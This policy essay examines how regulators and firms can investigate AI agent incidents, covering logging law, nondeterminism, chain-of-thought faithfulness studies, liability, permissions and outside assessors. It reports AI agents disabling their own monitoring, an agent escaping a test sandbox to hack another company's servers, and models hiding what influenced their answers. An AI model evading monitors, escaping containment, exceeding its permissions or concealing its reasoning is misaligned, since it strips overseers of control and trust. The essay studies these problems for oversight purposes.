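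What the insurer should do next depends on why the agent ended the policy. If the agent took "stop taking payments" to mean "end my policy", the insurer can change the prompt and contact other customers who have switched banks. If the agent ended the policy because of the note about expensive claims, the insurer may have been dropping people because they were ill. The list of actions fits both explanations, so the insurer can't use it to tell which is right.

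*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends keeping activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools, and giving investigators access on request. It sorts possible causes into three groups: the system, such as its training data; the context, such as malicious instructions hidden in a text the agent reads; and "cognitive" errors, such as misunderstanding a request. The misread email would be a cognitive error, while the note probably belongs to the context. An investigator who has only the activity log can't tell which of the two caused the incident.

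Outsiders usually have less information about an incident. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by METR, includes 24 incidents from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's system cards. It warns that public accounts often give so little detail that the incidents are hard to grade and interpret.

### What the law makes companies keep and report

Under the AI Act, risk assessment and pricing in health insurance are high-risk uses. The duties below may therefore not apply to an agent that only handles paperwork, so suppose this one also sets renewal prices.

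The logs that Article 12 requires should show what happened, at least in outline. But the article doesn't expressly require a copy of the prompt, the memory or the customer's file, so the version and inputs may be impossible to establish. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, although other laws, including financial rules for insurers, may require a longer period. If only the six-month minimum applied here, the insurer could lawfully have deleted the log two months before the hospital sent its bill.

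Article 73 requires providers to report *serious incidents*, which include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The normal deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident. It falls to 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. One mistaken cancellation might not qualify, but it could if the customer went without treatment and became seriously ill.

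The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. This comes closest to a requirement to find out whether the incident would happen again. The provider must also tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule is useful for learned systems because even well-meant retraining could destroy the only version on which anyone can reproduce the error.

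Article 86 gives the customer a right to an explanation when a decision based on a listed high-risk system has legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The insurer must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. "Our automated assistant cancelled your policy after reading your email" would cover the system's role. It is less clear whether the main elements include the note about her claims. The insurer may not know whether the note made any difference, and if it doesn't know, it can't fully explain why the policy was cancelled, even though the right covers that question.

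American frontier laws would not cover this cancellation. California's Senate Bill 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control over a frontier model that causes death or injury. A report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description and whether the developer was using the model internally, which covers little beyond what happened. Developers usually have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's 72-hour deadline will bring reports sooner than California's usual one, but often before anyone has had time to investigate the cause.

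### Why the same input can give a different answer

The obvious way to investigate is to give the agent the same email again. But language models usually choose their words partly at random. A model gives each possible next word or word fragment a score z, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of a word = e^(z/T) ÷ sum of e^(z/T) over all the words

T is the *temperature*, a setting that controls how often the less likely words come up. Suppose the agent is choosing between "update", with a score of 3, and "cancel", with a score of 1. It cancels about 12% of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 2% of the time at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, so does the chance that it cancels.

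If an agent makes an error in 12% of runs, an investigator who reruns the case once will probably see it do the right thing. Even ten reruns have about a 28% chance of missing the error. Agents also make many choices in a row. If each of 50 steps has a 2% chance of going differently, only about 36% of reruns will follow the original path.

The random choices come from a formula that starts from a number called a *seed*, so a company that logs the seed can repeat them. Variation from rounding is harder to control. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because rounding removes each 4, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. Servers process several customers' requests together in a *batch*, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. The agent's reply to one customer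 can therefore depend on how many other people were using the same server.

The effect is usually tiny, but it can change which of two words with almost equal scores the model picks, and the rest of the text may then differ. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab measured this by sending a large Qwen model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 word fragments, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

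When He rewrote the calculations so that the batch no longer affected the order of the additions, all 1,000 answers were identical. The repeatable version was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, it took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. Only the company that runs the servers can apply this fix, so an insurer that rents its model would have to ask for it in the contract. The insurer would still need a saved copy of everything the agent read.

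### Measuring whether it would happen again

An exact replay shows that the log is accurate for one run. To find out whether the error is likely to recur, an investigator needs to run the system many times with fresh random choices and measure how often the error occurs.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built an automatic investigator that works this way. In one case, Google's model Gemma-3-27B explained a short animation script and gave the wrong range for a function that produces random numbers. It made the mistake in 26 of 30 runs, which puts the underlying rate between about 69% and 96%. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", which didn't match how the code used them. When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30 runs.

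The insurer could do the same with a copy of the customer's file. Suppose the agent cancels the policy in 11 of 30 runs with the original file, in 10 of 30 without the note about claims, and in none when the email says "please update my bank details". The wording of the email is then the likely trigger, and the insurer knows that the error is common. The insurer can learn this without understanding the model's internal calculations. Three tools that read a model's activations did not help other AI agents predict the results of such edits.

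The method can also trace a failure to the company's own instructions. In another investigation, a model made up a file name when it called a tool. The cause was a line in the prompt that required a reply with "NO other text". Without that line, the model said the file was missing. An investigator who read only the log might have blamed the model.

Karvonen and colleagues estimate that a full investigation costs about $1–2, cheap enough to run for a single complaint. But they expect many of the written explanations to be partly wrong or to miss important causes, so they rely only on the measured effects of the edits. They also removed unstable cases from their evaluation data, such as a story whose heroine changes from Sarah to Anna after a trivial change to the prompt. A real incident may be unstable in the same way. The investigator could then still report how often the error occurs, but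 would have no useful explanation for it.

### Whether written reasoning reflects the cause

Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. An investigator who reads "the customer wants to end her policy" in the agent's chain of thought might close the case too soon.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue against treating a model's chain of thought as an explanation without further checks. They call a chain of thought *faithful* if its steps are sound, the answer depends on them, and no relevant cause is left out. A chain of thought can fail this test even when the answer is right. In one example, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, later uses the correct value of 13 without comment, and gets the right perimeter, so something outside the written steps must have corrected the error.

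Researchers usually plant a hint to test whether a model's stated reasoning omits something that influenced its answer. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a suggestion such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)". If the model switches to A, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Barez and colleagues report that in Anthropic's 2025 tests, the reasoning mentioned the hint in about 25% of such cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

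Newer results vary widely. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models with public parameters on 498 questions and found acknowledgement rates from 39.7% to 89.9%, which depended more on the model's family and training method than on its size. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the visible answers. Using the same questions and models, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that the reasoning and the answer diverged in 55.4% of 10,506 cases, ranging from 19.6% to 94.7% across models. An insurer that stores only the emails its agent sends would lose much of this evidence.

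An insurer that uses an AI model may be able to store only a summary of the model's reasoning. According to *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a replication on thirty models, the newest Claude models and all the GPT and Gemini models it tested show customers only a summary. The AI company may hold the full text, but the insurer doesn't.

The experiment closest to the cancelled policy concerns information that an agent finds for itself. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models questions on which people disagree, such as a county's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and included clues about the user's views. The clues were either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as a search of the user's emails. Some stated the view outright, while others were raw material the model had to infer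 it from. When an answer followed the user's view, the researchers checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to that view.

All 15 models recorded that decision less often when the clue came from a tool than when it came from the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Every model's rate was lowest when the tool returned raw material, which is how the call-centre note reached the insurer's agent. Telling the models to name the source of each relevant piece of information narrowed the gap for seven models and widened it for four. For some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because they recorded the decision less often when the clue was in the user's message.

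The study used prepared conversations with a single tool call and questions of opinion, so its percentages don't carry over to insurance. Such rates also depend heavily on how researchers measure them. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that the measured inconsistency between an agent's stated conclusion and its action varied about tenfold between two methods of extracting the conclusion. The replication on thirty models couldn't reproduce Anthropic's figure for DeepSeek-R1, and found that an older judging model rated the same reasoning as much less faithful than a newer one did. A regulator would be unwise to write any of these percentages into a rule, but the finding that models often leave out something that influenced them has held up across many models and several research groups.

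OpenAI's 2026 incident reports show the same gap between actions and causes outside the laboratory. The company knew what its agents had done, but ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that it had no "satisfying explanation" for their actions.

### What imperfect reasoning is still good for

Zaman and Srivastava reply in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that leaving out a hint doesn't make the reasoning false. Any short text must omit part of a huge calculation. In some of the models they tested, more than half of the reasoning labelled unfaithful counted as faithful on other measures. Investigators interview human witnesses even though they also leave things out.

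In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR gave models mathematics problems that they couldn't solve, along with clues to the answers. Some clues were so complicated that the model had to work through them in writing. Among 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. A second model that read the reasoning detected the use of clues 99.3% of the time, and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the runs that included no clue. In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot similarly found that 11 models followed simple hints without saying so, but rarely did this with hints that required calculation.

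The chain of thought is therefore better evidence of whether an agent planned something than of whether a remark influenced it. If the agent had worked out how to cancel policies and hide the cancellations from its supervisors, it would probably have needed to write some of that down. A remark about expensive claims requires no such reasoning, so it could change the decision without appearing in the text. METR's detector did well even with simple clues, but a correct answer to a very hard problem is suspicious in itself when it comes without a proper derivation, whereas "The customer wants to end her policy" looks like an ordinary misunderstanding.

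In the replication on thirty models, every model disclosed a hint more often when it led to a wrong answer than when it led to a right one. The median difference was 34 percentage points. Part of this was because models sometimes get a question right on a second try without any help. Excluding those questions reduced the difference to 19 points. The pattern is somewhat encouraging, because investigators mostly look at wrong decisions and so may see the more informative records.

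The written reasoning is most useful as a source of hypotheses. The investigator should run the case again without the note whether or not the reasoning mentions the customer's claims, because the lack of a mention proves very little about whether the claims affected the output.

### Blame without a full reconstruction

The customer can get her policy back without knowing why the agent cancelled it. She never asked to end it, so if the insurer had no other ground for cancelling, it has broken its contract. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, by Chris Reed and colleagues, describes a case in which a regulator took a similar view. The Dutch tax authority's scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate and that the fault lay in a poorly understood model. The Dutch data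 protection authority rejected the argument because whoever uses such a system is responsible for acting on its output.

The EU has also made it easier to sue the makers of software. Its revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers software, including AI systems, that goes on the market after 9 December 2026. Makers are liable for defective products even if they weren't careless, but the injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. With a learned system, nobody may know whether it was defective or whether a defect caused the damage.

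The directive lets a person who presents a plausible claim ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence that it holds. The court must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to comply, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Once a defect is established, the court also presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut all these presumptions.

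These rules give companies a reason to keep records, because a maker can use good logs to show that its product worked properly. The preamble adds that a product can count as breaking a safety rule if it lacks legally required logging functions. However, a company can only disclose the records it still has. The customer normally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, while the AI Act's minimum period for keeping logs is six months.

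The directive also covers only certain kinds of damage, mainly death, injury, damage to property and loss of private data. The hospital bill is a purely financial loss, so it wouldn't support a claim against the agent's maker. If the customer had postponed the operation and her health had suffered, she might have a claim.

Presumptions settle who pays, but a regulator can't use them to predict whether the agent will cancel someone else's policy tomorrow, which Reed and colleagues see as the regulator's main concern. They argue that retrospective oversight no longer manages risk effectively once AI acts autonomously. An agent's response is "unpredictable and irreproducible", they write, and a single breach is little evidence of whether that service or a similar one will fail in the same way again. They would give human reviewers live access to logs and test results, clear ways to raise the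 alarm, and possibly the power to suspend a system, though they expect other AI systems to do most of the monitoring in practice.

One run may be impossible to repeat, but investigators may still learn a lot about future runs. Gemma's error appeared in 26 of 30 runs and almost disappeared after one edit, which is the kind of pattern a supervisor wants to find. Retrospective oversight fails when the company hasn't kept the inputs or can no longer run the model. A rule on records could reduce both problems.

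Their argument about incentives is stronger. A company that monitors its agent closely creates evidence that it knew about a problem, while one that barely monitors it can say it didn't know. The directive's presumptions counter this incentive, but mostly in cases of physical harm. An agent could also act fast enough to cancel thousands of policies before the first complaint reached a regulator.

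Live oversight would still depend on the same records. Reed and colleagues quote a 2026 review for Britain's financial regulator, which calls for regulators and consumers to understand "what an agent did, on what authority, and with what result". A log of actions can provide all of that. A supervisor watching the insurer's agent in real time would see an email about a bank account followed by a cancellation, but could tell no better than a later investigator whether the note had mattered. The supervisor could, however, stop the agent after three such cancellations rather than three hundred.

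## Regulating firms, permissions and outcomes instead

A supervisor can stop the insurer's agent after three strange cancellations without knowing why it made them. The insurer could also remove the agent's permission to cancel policies, and a court could order the insurer to compensate its customer. None of these steps requires the agent's behaviour to follow from its declared function. A regulator who can't learn much from a technical file could therefore regulate the company, the system's permissions, or the harm it causes. These approaches also need evidence, and learned systems make some of it hard to get.

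### The company

American regulators approve medicines one product at a time, but much of their supervision of banks applies to the whole company. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, link this difference to the source of the risk. Once a pill leaves the factory, its maker rarely does anything that makes it more dangerous, whereas a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. They think the largest AI developers resemble banks. A developer can connect a model to new tools, run hundreds of copies of a small model together, or let a thief steal a valuable training method, and a certificate for one model would cover little of this.

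Their sample law would apply to any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing general AI. They expect spending to change more slowly than the models do and to be easier for legislators to follow. They also warn that a law covering only models with dangerous properties would give developers a reason not to look for those properties. The proposal targets the five to ten American companies at the frontier. It leaves out narrow systems, such as those processing insurance claims, so it wouldn't help an inspector assess a small company's CV tool.

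Licensed professionals are another precedent. A licensing body doesn't map a surgeon's brain. It checks her training, exams and supervised work, and can revoke her licence if she is negligent. This works partly because people with the same training tend to have similar abilities and make familiar mistakes, and partly because the surgeon wants to keep her licence. A language model can pass a law exam and still invent a court case, which few human graduates would do. Copies of one model may also answer millions of people, while a surgeon treats one patient at a time. But the managers of an AI company do fear losing a licence, so the comparison supports licensing companies more than licensing models.

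Illinois has moved in this direction with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed in July 2026. From 2028, developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also hire an independent auditor every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that neither California nor New York requires such audits. The Act also gives employees an anonymous way to report problems inside the company, with monthly updates on their reports.

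Illinois lets the developer choose its auditor, but the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and its fee can't depend on the result. In the Gujarat pollution experiment, the researchers also took the choice of auditor away from the factories.

The audit mainly tests whether the company "substantially complied" with the law's requirements, including the duty to follow its own framework. Suppose a framework promises two weeks of tests before each release to check whether the model can help someone make biological weapons. A company that runs those tests can pass the audit even if they were far too easy. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group ARI, criticizes the lack of any American law requiring a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and says that all three leading developers have weakened or worked around their own commitments. ARI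 is campaigning for federal rules, but the Illinois law does leave room for developers to weaken their commitments. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

A clean audit would therefore be evidence that the company does what it says. Its test reports are more believable if an outside auditor has found no false statements. The duties also carry over from one model to the next. But the tests inside the framework still have to represent real use, and a compliance audit can't make them representative.

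The law also depends partly on the models themselves, because it uses California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It would not cover a company whose models all stayed below that threshold, however much the company spent.

### Systems that never leave the company

Many product rules start to apply when a company sells or releases something. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines what happens when a developer uses its best systems only in-house. Employees may work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and a company may let such a system change its code or start training runs. The system has no customers who could complain about it, and there may be no release date on which to assess it.

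One comparison covers European and American rules as of January 2026. The EU's AI Act seems to cover a system that a company puts into service for its own use, but it exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. It isn't clear whether that exemption applies to a model that helps design its successor. California and New York address internal use explicitly, but don't define key terms such as "extensively". Companies there send summaries of the risks to the state, but not the underlying test data. Under a proposed federal law, regulators couldn't take enforcement action until a company released the system. They would also need to know which company to investigate, and they would have no sign that a purely internal system exists.

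Illinois requires similar summaries, normally every three months. Its frameworks must also cover models that get around oversight inside the company. The annual auditor will do some of the independent checking that Kwon and Casper found missing in the other two states.

An incident in July 2026 shows how narrow the reporting duties can be. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI agent escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to break into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. Illinois, like California, counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher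 catastrophic risk. A company might reasonably conclude that it didn't have to report a break-in that hurt nobody.

California is using older, more general law, and in November it sued OpenAI for public nuisance and unfair business practices. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the attorney general's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to use a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and said it had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

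To win, the state probably won't need to explain how the model's parameters produced the attack. Its case is about what OpenAI knew and did, so emails, risk reviews and decisions about the test environment may matter more than the agent's logs. This kind of traceability works no matter how opaque the model is. But a court examines those records only after something has gone wrong and the public has heard about it.

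### What the system can touch

The insurer could give its agent a database account that can change payment details but can't cancel policies. It could also program its payment system to reject any refund over €50 and any refund that would take the day's total over €1,000. The agent then couldn't refund more than €30,000 in a 30-day month, whatever it had learned.

The limit has to be outside the model to have this effect. A model may misinterpret or fail to follow a prompt instruction such as "never refund more than €50". Training doesn't provide a firm limit either. When Qin and colleagues trained agents to refuse certain actions, the agents became more cautious in general but didn't reliably learn the operator's specific rule. This happened with both small open models and frontier systems.

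In the proposed design, the separate program that enforces a robot's limits evaluates each action by what it reads, writes, changes or spends. An action's name isn't enough, because an AI insurance agent with a command called "update policy" could use it to cancel a policy by setting the end date to today. Memory poses a similar problem. A robot that has trouble with a flexible shelf might usefully store the note "grip lower", but the note "override grip limits when uncertain" would give it new authority unless the limits are kept outside its memory.

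An inspector can learn much more from a permission than from a declared function. If an AI agent may issue refunds only up to a limit, the program that rejects larger ones can be short and hand-written, so engineers can trace each line to a requirement, as they do in aviation. The program can also stay the same while the model changes every month. The inspector needs to know that every payment goes through the program, that nobody has altered it, and who approved any increase in the limit, but doesn't need a representative sample of the agent's behaviour.

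Permissions don't stop bad choices among permitted actions, such as a CV tool ranking older applicants unfairly. Permitted actions can also be harmful in combination. An agent that may read medical notes and email customers can send one customer's notes to another. To prevent this, the checking program would have to recognise medical information in an email. That takes judgement, so the company might use a second learned model to do it. The inspector would then again need representative tests, this time to find out how often the second model fails.

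A limit also holds only if the agent can't get around it. OpenAI meant its test environment to isolate the agent, but the agent got out. The claim that a system cannot do something often means that nobody has yet found a flaw that would let it, and AI models are getting better at finding flaws. The claim is stronger for a CV tool on a computer with no network connection than for a capable agent with access to many programs.

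### Paying for results

Regulators could also measure how AI affects people and leave the method to others. Hadfield and Clark propose *regulatory markets*, in which the government sets the outcome, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions or no unjustified discrimination in hiring. Private regulators must show that their methods achieve this outcome to get a licence. They compete for customers, and companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator. The government audits the regulators. Clark works at Anthropic, so he has an interest in how governments regulate AI.

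An employer's private regulator might connect its own software to the CV tool and sample rankings every day. Hadfield and Clark hope that competition will produce better inspection technology than a government would build, and that the same private regulators could work in many countries. However, employers might choose the most lenient regulator. The government's audits are meant to prevent this, and they could work for hiring because an auditor can measure the rankings again. Hadfield and Clark accept that this approach won't suit every situation.

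The American executive branch is considering a *self-regulatory organisation* for frontier developers. Every developer would have to belong to it, and its rules would have the force of law. A developer could appeal to the agency that supervises the organisation, and then to a federal court. Critics expect the industry to capture such a body. A proposal in Lawfare, a legal affairs site, tries to prevent this through the design of the organisation's governance and its relationship with the agency.

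Insurance can put a price on a tool's outcomes without a new regulator. Suppose one CV tool leads to 50 successful discrimination claims a year and another to five, at €20,000 each. An insurer can expect to pay €1 million a year for the first tool and €100,000 for the second, and will set its premiums accordingly. Employers learn something about the tools from the premiums, and the maker of the worse one has a reason to improve it, although nobody has explained either model. Premiums will be too low if rejected applicants never discover the discrimination, and past claims can be a poor guide to future ones after a tool is updated.

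For rare disasters, the approach breaks down. Imagine ten developers, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance every year of causing €100 billion of damage. The chance that none of them does so in ten years is

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90%

The insurer will therefore probably see no disasters. By the 3/n rule, 100 company-years without a disaster are compatible with a yearly risk of up to 3%, which is 30 times the true figure. The insurer can't tell from this record whether to charge for a risk of 3%, 0.1% or zero.

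The threat of paying damages is also too weak. Each developer's expected damage is €100 million a year (0.001 × €100 billion). A company with €10 billion in assets can't pay more than those assets, so its expected loss is only €10 million a year, a tenth of the damage it can expect to cause. Compulsory insurance could close part of the gap, but with no past claims to go on, the insurer would have to set its price by inspecting the developer's safety measures, and would face the same problems as a regulator. Money also can't undo a death, which limits what product liability can achieve too.

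### An argument that someone can attack

A *safety case* is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Nuclear and offshore oil companies have long used safety cases. OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had introduced these too, and would require a review before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release.

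The terms of an outside assessment that OpenAI agreed to in the same month, as quoted by thezvi, give an idea of what such an argument could contain. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, will examine four claims about subversion, meaning that a model secretly works against its developer:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Demanding tests do not provoke it.
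3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff used them.
4. The monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

None of these claims depends on what the model is for. Listing them this way also makes clear what each one relies on. A record of no attempts is weak evidence unless the monitors would have detected one. Even repeated attempts could go undetected if the model had found a blind spot it could use every time. METR's finding that models rarely solve hard problems without visible reasoning gives the fourth claim some support. The tests are weaker evidence because models can recognise them.

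A safety case gives a regulator a list of assumptions, and the regulator can ask what would follow if one of them were false. It doesn't make absence claims provable. The company also still chooses the claims, and Apollo's four claims wouldn't cover a thief who copies the model. Someone outside the company therefore has to have access and look for what the argument leaves out.

### Assessors inside the companies

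In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff offices, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears its designs could leak because the METR staff may also work for its competitors. Anthropic says it will generally try to share design details, after internal approval, when an assessment needs them.

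Anthropic's other assessors have fewer rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the company's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs permission to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models while they train. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish findings.

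The table compares METR's and Apollo's terms with those of the future auditors in Illinois.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Illinois auditors, from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | Anthropic | OpenAI | The developer |
| What they examine | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims about subversion | Compliance with the law's framework duties |
| Limits on access | No customer data, privileged information or model design | Must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff who lack its advance approval | All necessary material, but the developer may restrict notes and copies |
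| What the company can withhold | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion | Trade secrets and security information, with a reason |
| The assessors' remedy | May publicly dispute the redactions | May explain how redactions affect the conclusions | None specified |

OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But if an employee tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a weekend, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for instance from the logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. A regulator would then know that information was missing but might not know what it was.

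In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, criticised the terms of OpenAI's agreements with its assessors. She said that the assessors have narrow assignments, that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. OpenAI's chief executive had promised "employee-like access" in September. thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of that promise.

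Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the parallel isn't perfect. The biggest difference is that bank examiners work for the state and have legal powers, while METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists the company's own requirements for an assessor, which include financial independence and the ability to notice when a test has failed because a model is only pretending to be aligned.

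Even so, assessors inside a company can find out things that no technical file can show. They can see which version staff are using that week, read incident records before anyone summarises them, and ask why a test was dropped. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was an earlier step in this direction. METR examined several companies' most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and plans to repeat this periodically, whether or not a company has released anything. The companies approved which private information METR could disclose, so readers couldn't judge what was missing. METR's right to dispute redactions at Anthropic improves on this arrangement.

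### Military systems

Most of these checks are missing in the military, where mistakes by learned systems can kill people. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, and the Illinois law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. No market authority inspects military systems, and armed forces often keep incident reports secret.

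The main legal check is a *weapons review*. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to examine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would comply with international law. Some states, including the United States, have not ratified the protocol. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, argue that the duty probably binds these states too, as customary law, but that one review before use isn't enough for a system that keeps changing.

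A system's use can change as well as its software. Project Maven began as an American tool for analysing video, and its operators later adapted it for choosing targets, which an approval for video analysis wouldn't cover. Assaad and Dorsey also think that Lavender and Gospel, Israeli systems that generate targets in Gaza, could in principle pass the formal review. They are more concerned about how an army uses such systems, because the systems produce targets so fast that careful checking becomes difficult.

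Military AI systems are harder to test than civilian ones because an army can't randomly sample the conditions of its next war. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weapon trained on many landscapes but tested only in temperate Europe. Its makers may tune it to do well in those tests and, without noticing, make it worse in the tropics. No binding standards govern how armies design, validate or deploy such systems.

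Under this proposal, extra oversight would depend on how a system works, not on labels such as "fully autonomous". It would apply to systems that can't function without machine learning that brings particular risks, such as failure in unfamiliar places, and that help decide or advise on the use of lethal force. A system would still qualify if a human gave final approval. This rule is better than one based on declared function because it would cover a video tool once an army started using it to choose targets.

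NATO's members adopted principles for military AI in October 2021, including one on explainability and traceability. An output is traceable if someone can link it to the inputs that led to it, and explainable if they can also describe that link in terms people understand. NATO asks only for an "appropriate" level of each and has published no threshold.

Armies also have a reason to want weapons that are less predictable and less explainable. An enemy who can predict what a weapon will do can avoid or trick it, and a leaked explanation could show how. The army can resolve part of this conflict by keeping the records for its own investigators. A patrol drone could choose its route with random numbers and store the seed, so that the enemy couldn't predict the route but an investigator could reconstruct it exactly. Target recognition is harder to protect, because an enemy who captures the drone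 may be able to run its model and find out what it mistakes for a tank.

Some people would accept a weapon that nobody can explain if it hits fewer civilians, since an explanation comes only after the damage. This is a serious argument where there is good evidence of accuracy, but that evidence depends on representative tests, which are very hard to obtain for war. A military that can't explain its mistakes will also find it harder to correct them.

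The public has no reconstruction of the strike on a school in Minab in 2026, during the American and Israeli war on Iran, only press reports and company statements. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) puts the number of children killed at about 120. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir, which makes the current Maven system, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic's chief executive said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role Claude had played, if any, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026).

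The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. The military would need better data if the problem was old intelligence, or slower human checks if it was overreliance. Outsiders can't tell which it needs, and apparently the model's maker can't either.

Permissions may be the most promising thing to regulate in weapons. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes that inspectors enforcing a treaty check which functions an AI could command. In a drone, they might designate the part that releases weapons as a "verification zone" and inspect only that. If no AI can control that part, the drone complies, and its owner can keep the rest secret. Inspectors could also look for AI chips and check what those chips are connected to. Afterwards, a cryptographic fingerprint of the software would show whether anyone had changed it.

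These inspectors would check the physical wiring between a chip and a weapon, which is much easier than checking how a model will behave. Under a Cold War treaty, inspectors used neutron readings to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which had an identical first stage. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* points out that a model's parameters give no comparable outward sign of whether the model will escalate a conflict. CSET acknowledges that its methods need more research before anyone knows whether they are practical. These methods would also miss a system that only recommends targets and leaves a person to press the button, even if that person hardly ever disagrees with it.

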